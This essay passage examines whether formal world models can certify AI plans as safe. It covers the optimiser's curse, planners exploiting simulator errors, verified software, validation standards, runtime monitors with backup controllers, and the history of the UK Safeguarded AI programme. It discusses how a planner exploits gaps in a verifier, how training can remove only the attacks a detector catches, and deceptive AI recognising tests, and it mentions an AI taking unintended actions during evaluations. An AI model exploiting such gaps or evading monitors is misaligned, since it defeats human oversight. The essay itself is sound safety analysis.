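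Suppose the grid dispatcher's model leaves out the possibility that gas plants freeze at the same time. The omission hardly matters for plans that keep other kinds of power station running. But if gas is the cheapest way to cover a winter peak, a planner that minimises cost will favour plans that rely on gas alone, and the model underestimates the risk of those plans.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

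Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is right on average. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

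The general argument is short. Let vᵢ be the true value of plan i and xᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ its estimated value, where the error eᵢ averages zero. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best. Hence

E[ max xᵢ ] ≥ max vᵢ ≥ E[ true value of the chosen plan ].

The disappointment grows with the number of plans. If N plans are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by an average of at most σ√(2 ln N). That average is about 3.2σ for a thousand plans and 5.3σ for ten million. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* relates the effect to overfitting, in which a rule chosen because it did best on past data does worse on new data.

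Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what seemed plausible beforehand. This removes the expected disappointment if the starting beliefs are right. But if all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same belief, the correction moves each one the same fraction of the way towards that belief, so their order doesn't change. The planner then picks the same plan, with a lower estimate of its value.

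For safety, rare large errors in the model matter more than small errors throughout it. Suppose the model is good enough that the verifier wrongly certifies only one plan in a million. A plan picked at random is almost certainly sound, but a planner that generates ten million candidates will produce about ten that are wrongly certified, and the chance that it produces none is about 1 in 22,000.

The danger then depends on how the bad plans score. If they score no differently from the rest, the chance that the planner picks one is still one in a million. If all ten are in the top-scoring 1 percent, and the winner is equally likely to be any of those 100,000 plans, the chance is one in 10,000. If a bad plan has the highest score of all, the planner picks it every time. This last case is plausible because precautions usually lower a plan's score, and a plan that the model wrongly predicts to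 be safe can skip them.

### What a sound model changes

A sound model avoids this problem because it allows everything the real system can do. Its limit on harm holds for every plan, including whichever one the search finds, however many the AI tries. The planner may misjudge how good a plan is, but the real risk can't exceed the certified limit.

A statistical version of this also holds. Suppose the builders are 95 percent confident that their set of possible processes contains the real one, and they fixed the set before the search began. Searching ten million plans doesn't reduce that confidence, because every certificate is good if the set contains the real process. If it doesn't, the planner may well find a plan that depends on the gap.

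Critics and defenders of the hypothesis can both accept the optimiser's curse, but they disagree about whether people can write a useful model that is sound for every plan a capable AI might think of. A good forecasting record doesn't settle this, because it covers only strategies that someone has already tried.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers models that are not sound. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. It proves that almost every inexact model is exploitable once policies can vary continuously, for instance through small changes in the probability of an action. Restricting the planner to policies that are nearly optimal, or that hardly randomise, doesn't prevent this.

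The theorem is less damaging to safety proofs than it sounds, partly because the difference between the two policies may be tiny. Also, a certificate only has to show that a plan's risk is below a limit, so a sound model can rank two safe plans in the wrong order without causing harm.

The paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look before a large misranking becomes possible. Suppose each hour without a blackout is worth 1, each hour of blackout is worth 0, and the model's probabilities are off by at most δ per hour. We want to rule out any pair of policies where the model prefers one by more than an hour of blackout and reality prefers the other by more than an hour. This guarantee holds up to a horizon of

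1 + 1/√δ hours,

where later hours count for less and the horizon is the total weight of all the hours. With the error of 0.0001 assumed earlier for a very good grid simulator, the limit is 101 hours, or about four days. Planning over a 720-hour month would require an error below about two in a million. The paper proves that this bound is tight, so a longer guarantee needs more information about the model than the size of its error.

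### Planners that exploit their models

By the mid-1990s, roboticists knew that a controller optimised in a simulator could depend on the simulator's mistakes and fail on a real robot. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In the least random version, the agent found movements that kept the monsters from firing. It scored close to the maximum there but did no better than random play in the real game. Training in a more random version raised the agent's score in the real game more than fivefold.

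Robot world models still make this kind of error. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave one model 484 action sequences that had failed in a simulator, and it rated about 80 percent of them as successes. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner on a model's predictions and examined the planner's failures. When the robot's gripper missed a cube, the model often predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway, an error that more searching can't correct.

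When a plan fails, the model may have scored plans wrongly, or the planner may not have found a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by having the model score a plan known to work. In a task where a disc pushes a block into place, one model scored the working plan better than anything the planner had tried in 29 of 34 failures, so the planner had searched too little. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the working plan never scored better than the planner's own candidates.

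The scoring rule itself was good. It ranked a successful Metaworld plan above a failed one 94 percent of the time when given their real outcomes, but only 54 percent of the time when given the model's predicted outcomes, barely better than chance. Averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations without the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

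So exploitation is common but not universal. In two of the four environments that Jia and colleagues studied, planning failed mostly because there was too little search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the direction in which predicted reward rises fastest with planners that sample plans. All of them received less reward than predicted, by nearly the same amount. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual reward on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because its planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

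Replanning can also hide a model's errors. In a maze studied in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), the planner's candidates included a successful plan in 90.3 percent of episodes, but the top-scoring candidate succeeded in only 56.2 percent. With replanning, one of the models still reached the goal about 90 percent of the time. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports a smaller benefit: success rose from 36 to 52 percent when the planner could observe real outcomes and plan again. Replanning helps in a maze because a robot can turn round after a wrong move, which an AI can't do once it has released a pathogen.

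Researchers have also tried to repair the models. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) does this by having a judge compare pairs of event sequences generated by the model. The judge picks the more realistic sequence rather than the more successful one, because an agent that walks through a wall will often reach its goal sooner. In the experiments, a program that knew the true rules stood in for human judges.

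| Work | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Train the model on altered actions whose real outcomes are known | 80% of failing actions rated as successes | 30–43% |
| Sommer and Schilling | Retrain the model on the planner's failures, then retrain the planner | 92.7% and 85.3% of tasks solved, with two different models | 95.0% and 93.3% |
| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | Train the model on 1,600 comparisons | 84–88% of maze moves predicted correctly | 94–97% |

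Despite these improvements, the repaired models are far from sound. A maze model that is right about 95 percent of moves still contains many false shortcuts. Sommer and Schilling don't know when exploitation will return. In Xu and colleagues' main test, the repair also increased the share of successful actions that the model rated as failures, from 31 to 38 percent. On another set of tasks, their model rated only 2.5 percent of failing actions as successes, but it rated nearly every action as a failure, including 99.4 percent of the successful ones.

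Repairing a world model with recorded failures requires those failures to happen first, at least in an accurate simulator. *WoVR* (2026) instead keeps updating the world model as the policy changes, because training inside a fixed model rewards the policy for exploiting the model's errors. Nobody can collect recorded failures for a catastrophe, and human judges can spot a robot passing through a wall much more easily than a wrong infection rate.

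All of these recent models are neural networks, whereas the hypothesis requires an explicit model that scientists can read. Mistakes in an explicit model should be easier to find and correct, but a planner is no less likely to use the ones that remain. The planners in these experiments were also much less capable than the AI envisioned in the 2022 plan.

### Software flaws that nobody has found

A model of a computer can't list flaws that are still unknown, so a commenter under Kolly and Segerie's explanation proposed penalising any action that might exploit one. The commenter who raised the problem had asked only for a guarantee that the screen always shows correctly which program is running. Even for this small guarantee, the person who proposed the penalty conceded that safety and usefulness conflict.

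The rule works only if the check is sound. If developers instead use a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks, and train the AI until the detector finds nothing, training can remove the attacks the detector catches and leave only those it misses.

Verified software makes the check easier because it rules out whole classes of flaws. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system) that keeps programs separate from each other. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. AI can greatly reduce the work such proofs require, but people still have to decide what the proofs should assume.

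HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this kind of software against professional attackers. At the start, the attackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved, for example, that it ignores any message without valid credentials. The attackers had the full source code and six weeks, but they couldn't break in.

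In a later, harder test, the researchers put an ordinary Linux system on board, separated from the flight controls by seL4, and gave the attackers full control of Linux. The attackers destroyed the camera software running on it but couldn't disrupt the flight. They also couldn't disrupt the flight of a Boeing helicopter protected in the same way.

This is some of the best evidence that a guarantee about a model can hold against a determined opponent. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple called cyberattacks fundamentally defendable, unlike other kinds of attack. But HACMS excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors that could let a program read memory it wasn't authorized to read. A proof that assumes the processor works correctly can't rule out such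 flaws.

CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), had a similar record. A team led by John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. Fisher and colleagues report that the bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used six years of processor time found no errors in the verified core.

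The proofs were valid, and the errors were in their assumptions. Verifying a microkernel requires relatively few assumptions, mainly about a processor with a published manual. Verifying a grid dispatcher also requires assumptions about weather, fuel and customers. Even the assumed boundary of a test can be wrong. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations.

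### Unknown physics and unfamiliar technology

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that people could build containers which a superintelligence couldn't escape for at least another 20 or 30 years. He said new physics could change this, but he considers it distant. His estimate is an expert's judgement with no calculation behind it, and it applies to a contained AI, not one that acts freely in the world. A one-month licence for a grid controller would fit easily within that period, but the 2022 plan, with its time limit of decades, might not.

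Unfamiliar uses of known physics are a more immediate problem. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search on real hardware to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits worked as a radio, using the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Known physics explains this, but an ordinary circuit diagram would have left out both the antenna and the computers.

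Chemistry offers many more such opportunities. The commenter with experience in quantum chemistry wrote that simulations can't even reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. An AI might design a tiny machine that depends on weak forces the usual approximations miss, and the model could check the design only if it were as accurate as the AI's own understanding. The commenter suggested letting the AI write recipes and predict their effects, while people carry out the experiments in isolated laboratories.

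Another commenter expected a superintelligent AI to build a specialised tool for quantum chemistry, much as researchers built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Such a tool could become part of the world model if it had proven error bounds. Without them, a planner's search for useful molecules would also favour molecules that only look useful because of the tool's errors.

### Other AIs and the AI itself

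The world that the model describes contains the AI under verification and will also contain other AI systems. Two mathematical limits seem to be obstacles to modelling them.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behavior, such as ever sending an email, unless all programs have that property or none do. For any program P that sends no email, we can write a new program that runs P and then sends one. The new program sends an email if and only if P stops, so a perfect email checker could tell whether P stops, which Turing's result rules out.

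As with hybrid systems, proofs about particular cases, such as seL4, are still possible, and a verifier can reject any program that comes without one. A neural network of fixed size also does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so questions about a single output are decidable in principle, although the answer may take far too long to compute. Developers can therefore design their own AI to be easier to check, but they can't make a rival do the same.

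The limits on self-prediction are just as easy to overstate. An AI that reads each prediction of its behaviour and does the opposite makes each one wrong, as the factories did with the demand forecast. A computer with n bits of memory also can't store an exact copy of its own state plus even one bit about the rest of the world, because it has only 2ⁿ possible states.

Both arguments are about exact predictions. A model that can't predict an exact value can still give a correct range, and a range such as "this controller requests between 0 and 500 megawatts from each station" takes very little memory to store. The world model also takes the AI's actions as an input, so it doesn't have to predict them. But self-prediction becomes a problem again if the AI can alter its own hardware or if copies of it are running elsewhere.

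A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation warned that introducing such a system into civilisation would create "Gödelian problems of the limits of self-modelling". This is a good reason to doubt exact long-range forecasts of a society that uses the system, but it doesn't rule out putting bounds on what that society will do.

Other AIs are harder to model than people. A modeller can allow both every action within their abilities, but nobody knows the limits of an AI more capable than any that exists. The dispatcher's proof assumes that two stations fail together at most once in ten million intervals. That might be true of accidents, but an AI that breaks into the control software could switch off two stations on purpose.

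Such an attacker could also read the model to learn which assumptions to break. A commenter in the same discussion suggested keeping the formal models private for a different reason, to stop others from training their own AIs on them, but admitted that this would make it harder to involve many researchers. Dalrymple's proposal for checking the assumptions depends on thousands of scientists reading them. Secrecy may matter less where the defences are strong, since the attackers of the HACMS quadcopter had all its source code and still failed. But few of the assumptions in a model of a power grid are as well supported as the ones behind the quadcopter.

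## How could the model's adequacy be tested?

A program can check every step of the blackout proof, but not whether power stations fail together as rarely as the proof assumes. To check that assumption, someone has to compare the model with the grid. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that no such comparison can establish that a model of a natural system is true.

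### Adequate for what?

They argue that a proof is conclusive only in a closed system, where nothing outside the premises can affect the result. Suppose a colleague says they will stay home and work if it rains. It rains, but they are out because their mother has died. The statement was sincere but incomplete. Models of groundwater or climate are incomplete in the same way, because they rely on incomplete measurements and on assumptions about everything they leave out.

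A model can match past data without being adequate, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel. Suppose a grid model overstates both wind power and demand by 100 megawatts, so its figure for spare capacity is correct. If an AI then doubles the number of wind farms, the wind error grows to 200 megawatts, and the model overstates spare capacity by 100 megawatts.

Modellers often hold back part of their data for a final test. Oreskes and colleagues observe that hydrological models almost always need more tuning at that stage, so the test becomes part of the calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy" and doubt that such a model can justify claims about, for example, the long-term safety of a nuclear waste site. However, they accept that many varied successes make a model more credible.

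The philosopher Wendy Parker shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks they ask the wrong question. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that everyone usually knows from the start that a model is false, because its builders simplified on purpose. She would test whether it is *adequate for a purpose*. In the version of her definition most relevant here, a model is adequate if people who use it in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve their goal. Climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

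On this definition, adequacy depends on the user and the method as well as the model. A grid model that is adequate for a planner comparing a hundred schedules may be inadequate for one that searches ten million, so adequacy has to be reassessed when the planner improves, even if the model hasn't changed. The standard is also hard to apply when the people producing data or a model don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026) makes this objection about biological data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, and it would also apply to a world model that thousands of scientists write for other people's AI systems.

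For safety verification, adequacy could mean the following. For every plan the planner can propose, under stated conditions and up to a stated time horizon,

if the verifier certifies that harm has probability at most d, its real probability is at most d.

Some useful plans must also pass, or a model that certifies nothing would count as adequate.

One blackout wouldn't refute this claim about the grid, because the certificate allows a small risk. The assumptions are easier to test separately. A single five-minute rise in demand of 230 megawatts would refute the limit of 200. The limit on double failures is harder to test. A year has 105,120 five-minute intervals, so if the chance per interval is at most one in ten million, the chance of any double failure in a year is at most about 1 percent. A double failure in the first year would be strong evidence against the model, but a year without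 one would be only weak evidence for it, since a rate ten times the limit would still give a 90 percent chance of a clean year.

### How engineers check a simulation

After the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators called on NASA to improve how it develops, documents and uses simulations. Under its current standard, NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024), engineers first record what a model is for and which decisions it will inform. They then rate each decision on two five-point scales, one for the consequences of getting it wrong and one for how much it depends on the model. These ratings determine how strictly the standard applies.

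The highest rating for dependence means that engineers have no data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model. A certificate for an unprecedented AI system that could cause a catastrophe would get the highest rating on both scales. It makes sense to demand the most evidence in such cases, even though they have the least available.

The engineers next check the code, which should contain everything in the design and nothing more. They also estimate numerical errors, such as those from rounding or dividing time into steps. Neither check needs any data about the event the model is supposed to predict. A small proof checker can do much of the equivalent work for a certificate. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, judged that engineers can make such checks with high confidence, and that the major bottleneck is *validation*, the comparison of the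 model with reality.

NASA grades validation from 0 to 4. The last column applies the grades to a model of how a grid collapses.

| Level | Evidence required | Example for grid collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation | Data from collapses of this grid under all the relevant conditions |
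| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, across much of its range | Data from severe faults that engineers cause on this grid on purpose |
| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements of a representative system | Data from collapses of similar grids |
| 1 | The purpose is clear, and the concept and requirements are correct | Experts agree that the model contains the right mechanisms |
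| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None of the above |

At levels 2 to 4, engineers may also compare the model with a more detailed one that has already reached the level being tested for. A model of the grid on ordinary days could reach level 4. A model of a grid collapse could reach about level 2 at best, and a model of an epidemic caused by an organism that doesn't exist yet would probably stay at level 1.

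A sound model also needs a stricter comparison than the standard's minimum, which is that the model's range of uncertainty overlaps with the measured range. For a safety proof, the whole measured range should lie inside the model's range. If a model limits peak demand to between 900 and 1,000 megawatts and the measurements put it between 980 and 1,050, the ranges overlap, but demand may have been 1,040, which the model rules out.

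*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to find out which ones matter. In the blackout proof, the limit on double failures could be about three and a half times higher before the daily risk exceeded one in ten thousand. The limit on demand has no slack, because the batteries only just cover the worst case it allows, so engineers should measure demand surges especially carefully. But they can vary only the inputs the model has. If the model contains no link between cold weather and gas supply, sensitivity analysis won't reveal that the link matters.

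If engineers use a model outside the conditions in which they validated it, NASA requires a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how far, and how this may affect the results. A planner that looks for untried strategies would often trigger such a warning. The verifier could reject plans that trigger it, but this would rule out many useful ones. NASA's standard sets no minimum level of evidence. Teams must determine and report the level, and whoever relies on the model makes the decision.

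The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar method for simulations of medical devices. In FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on its final guidance, the agency's Pras Pathmanathan explains the nine steps. Manufacturers start with a narrow real-world question. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Does this implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is acceptable. They then describe how the model will help answer the question and assess the risk of relying on the model. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence should be, for example by testing more samples.

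Manufacturers also judge adequacy twice. Before the study, they explain why the evidence they plan to collect would be enough, and the agency recommends asking for its opinion at that point. After the study, they judge whether the evidence they collected is enough. Safety verifiers could usefully copy this, because it is harder to excuse a disappointing result after publishing the standard it had to meet.

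Both agencies are extending this work to AI. The device guidance excludes purely machine-learning models, but FDA's draft on drugs and biological products, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, includes a step for deciding whether an AI model is adequate for its use. NASA's revised handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the simulation standard to AI models.

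Engineers have to test a model indirectly when the event it predicts has never happened. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a nuclear reactor. Scientists might check the model against releases of other materials elsewhere, but if those took place on flat land and the reactor stands among hills, a good result supports the model only weakly. The FDA faces a similar problem with MRI scanners, which can heat metal implants. Validating a model of this heating on patients could burn them, so manufacturers test the implant on a laboratory bench instead. An implant heats up by the same physics on a bench as in a patient, but a small, harmless manipulation of a market may not work like a large one.

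### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has run n times without failing. If the true chance of failure per run were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For a limit of one failure per million hours, this gives the 3 million hours mentioned earlier, or 342 years of running one system. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

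Running 342 grids for one year would also give 3 million hours, but much weaker evidence. If a severe cold spell strikes a region every fifty years on average, one grid there would go through about seven in 342 years. In a single year, 342 grids in that region would probably go through none, and if a cold spell did come, it would hit them all at once.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft-control software required to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this requirement would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

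Developers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Developers can also build several versions and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates and that the other arguments for it are too weak. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

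Slow systems are an exception, because testers can run them faster than real time. The grid dispatcher makes only 288 decisions a day. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each decision, about ten days of testing without a failure would support the claim that the dispatcher fails at most once in ten thousand days. Collecting the same evidence from a real grid would take 82 years. But the simulator has to generate the weather, demand and breakdowns, so the test relies on the model whose adequacy is in question.

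All these calculations also assume that future conditions resemble test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should expect them to differ, because the AI itself will create situations that have never occurred. They add that it is hard to rule out, through testing, a deceptive system that recognises when it is being tested.

Theoretical understanding can help engineers more than counting failures can. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but engineers had many collapses to learn from, and the improved rate is still far above one in a million. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can justify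 only relatively modest levels of reliability.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof can make the calculated risk as small as one likes, but the calculation might rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's probability really means the probability of the outcome if the argument is correct. The total risk is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

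Suppose a proof puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that the world model is unsound, and in that case a 1 percent chance of harm. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the proven figure. If the proof were improved to one in a billion, the total would hardly change. Further work on the proof is useless at this point, and all the remaining effort should go into the model or into limiting the damage when it is wrong.

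Ord and colleagues apply the idea to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at an Oxford conference put the probability of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw is 10³¹ times larger. The number 10⁻⁴⁰ is therefore meaningless as an estimate of the total risk. This doesn't make the collider dangerous, since a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion.

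Ord and colleagues write that a flaw can be in the theory, the model of the problem or the calculation. A machine-checked certificate nearly eliminates errors in the calculation. For a power grid, the underlying physical theory is also very unlikely to be wrong, so any flaw is most likely to be in the model.

Scientists have often underestimated their errors, even for quantities they could measure repeatedly, and this record is some evidence of how likely a model is to be unsound. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The correct value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error. Robert Millikan's 1913 figure for the charge of the electron was off by about three times his stated error, largely because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. In 1986 Max Henrion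 and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of several physical constants and found that physicists had repeatedly made their error ranges too narrow.

The 1 percent in the example may therefore be optimistic. To show from experience that fewer than one in a hundred such models is unsound, we would need about 300 comparable models whose assumptions had all proved correct. Nobody has such a record for models used to certify advanced AI.

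### Tests that could fail early

Testing can't prove that a model is adequate, but it can reveal failures while the stakes are still low. One failed test refutes only one model, whereas the hypothesis claims that people can build a good one. The hypothesis itself would be in doubt if modellers kept repairing their models and each new version failed on fresh data as often as the last, or if the repairs made the limits so loose that no useful plan could pass. To check for either outcome, modellers would have to freeze each version before testing it and publish every failure.

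Modellers can test the model by publishing limits before a winter begins and counting how often outcomes fall outside them. They don't have to wait for a disaster, because smaller events can test the same assumptions. Suppose the grid has ten power stations, each of which breaks down about five times a year, and the model assumes that breakdowns are independent and spread evenly over the year. The model then gives a chance of about one in ten million that two stations break down in any given five minutes, and it predicts only one or two breakdowns during the coldest ten days of the year.

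If there are eight breakdowns in cold weather, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of seeing at least that many if it were right is about one in ten thousand. Cold-weather breakdowns would be roughly six times as frequent as in the model, and double failures more than thirty times as frequent, even if each station still failed independently on those days. The risk of a blackout on a cold day would be around ten times the limit. The engineers would learn this from ordinary breakdowns, without any blackout. They should choose the test beforehand, because someone who looks for a suspicious pattern afterwards will find one in any winter.

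**Held-out interventions.** A model can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of an action, as the Lucas critique showed. Zou (2026) makes the same point in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* about a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. Organisers could test for this by changing something on the grid, such as the evening price in one district, and hiding the result until the modellers have submitted their predictions.

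It would be even better to let the planner choose some of the changes. It would search the model for the highest-scoring plans, and engineers would carry out small, reversible versions of them. This would test the model where an error would matter, whereas randomly chosen changes mostly test it under ordinary conditions. The method can't reveal effects that appear only at full scale, such as those of ten thousand depots charging their vans at once.

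Operators could pay anyone who finds a real event that the model rules out. The 2022 plan includes the opposite search, for surprising histories that the model permits. An old logbook that records a demand rise of 230 megawatts would be enough if the model rules out such a rise.

If two groups search separately for omissions in the model, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one group finds 40 omissions and the other finds 30, including 24 that the first group also found. The second group has found 24 of the first group's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all omissions, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the groups have found 46, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some omissions are harder for everybody to notice, as the most important ones seem likely to be.

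**Independent teams.** Several teams could also model the same grid without seeing each other's work, then calculate the risk of the same plan. If one team puts it between 1 and 3 in 100,000 and another between 1 and 2 in 1,000, at least one model is unsound, and this can be discovered before any blackout. Agreement is much weaker evidence, as shown by the 27 programs and by Birge's figure for the speed of light, which was a considered average of measurements by several groups. The teams should therefore differ in their data and training, and at least one should be paid to look for errors in the others' models.

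### Monitors and backup controllers

In the sum from Ord and colleagues, the total risk can also be reduced by making harm less likely when the model is wrong. Runtime monitors are meant to do this, and they work best with sound models. If a model rules out a rise of more than 200 megawatts and the meters show 230, then either the model or a meter is wrong, and the AI should stop relying on the proof. If a model only gives some events a low probability, engineers have to choose a threshold for the alarm. False alarms in 1 percent of checks would interrupt the dispatcher about three times a day.

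Monitors work badly for assumptions about rare events. A monitor can't detect that the limit on double failures is wrong until a double failure happens, and by then there may be a blackout. The system also has to interpret the changes it notices. As Zou observes, a self-driving car has to work out what worsening visibility means for safe driving.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a simplex design in which a simple backup controller takes over once the monitor raises the alarm. The verifier has to check only that the backup could still recover.

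Suppose the grid's backup controller only starts a set of emergency gas plants. The plants take ten minutes to start, after which they can meet any demand the model allows. For simplicity, assume that no other station fails. Demand can rise by up to 200 megawatts every five minutes, so it can rise by up to 400 while the plants are starting. The grid is in a *recoverable* state if it has at least 400 megawatts to spare.

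Now suppose 650 megawatts are spare, and the AI wants to save money by shutting down a plant. Before each action, a small program calculates the worst that could happen in the next five minutes:

| AI's proposal | Spare capacity after the action | Worst case five minutes later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a 50-megawatt plant | 600 | 400 | Allow |
| Shut down a 100-megawatt plant | 550 | 350 | Refuse, and start the backup |

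The program allows an action only if every state that could follow is recoverable. So if the grid starts in a recoverable state, it will be in one at every later decision, and whenever the program rejects an action, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. This holds however clever or hostile the AI's proposals are, provided the AI can affect the grid only through them.

This helps a lot because the proof now covers a simple backup and a short calculation instead of an inscrutable network. But the design has three requirements, and catastrophic risks tend to violate them.

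There has to be a recoverable state. A grid operator can start more power plants, but nobody can recall a virus that has left the laboratory or a message that someone has read. The program would have to refuse any action that might lead to such a release, so the model would need to recognise those actions beforehand.

The warning also has to come early enough. In February 2021 the Texas grid came within five minutes of a total collapse, according to its operator. Emergency plants that need ten minutes to respond would have been too late. The operator saved the grid by ordering utilities to cut off customers, which is much faster but causes serious harm in freezing weather.

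Finally, the model of the backup has to be sound. The 400-megawatt threshold depends on the limit on demand and on the claim that the emergency plants start within ten minutes. In a cold spell that freezes the gas supply, the backup would fail for the same reason as the stations it was supposed to replace. A backup is most valuable if it relies on different assumptions from the main system. For example, switches that disconnect customers don't need gas, but they have to leave the facilities that supply gas connected.

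In the earlier example, the total risk would fall to about two in a million if a monitor and backup reduced the chance of harm under an unsound model from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 successful rehearsals. Each would have to begin with a realistic error in the model, and engineers can rehearse only the errors they have thought of.

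## How far has the building got, and who could check the result?

Safeguarded AI, the UK programme that took up the question, has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis divided the work into three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and certificates. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use them, and application teams would try the result on real problems. ARIA, the agency behind the programme, planned to give the machine-learning money to one large research effort. Dalrymple also hoped that if the programme showed an AI could do valuable work behind a verifier, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only in that way.

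Most of this plan has changed. In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the skills he had meant to fund, and that he would more likely than not choose no team. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, the £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

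ARIA then changed the programme's applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had started work in spring 2025. ARIA let them finish but cancelled the second phase, which would have continued the work on physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director in spring 2026. He had served nearly three years, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives the usual term as three years, so his departure isn't a sign that the programme had failed. He stayed on as an adviser.

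Ammann announced the new direction in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Teams would use AI to write and verify critical software in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers would test the results of each sprint. By December 2026 ARIA had put £22 million into eight such projects, whose targets range from containers for AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

### Reasons that don't bear on the hypothesis

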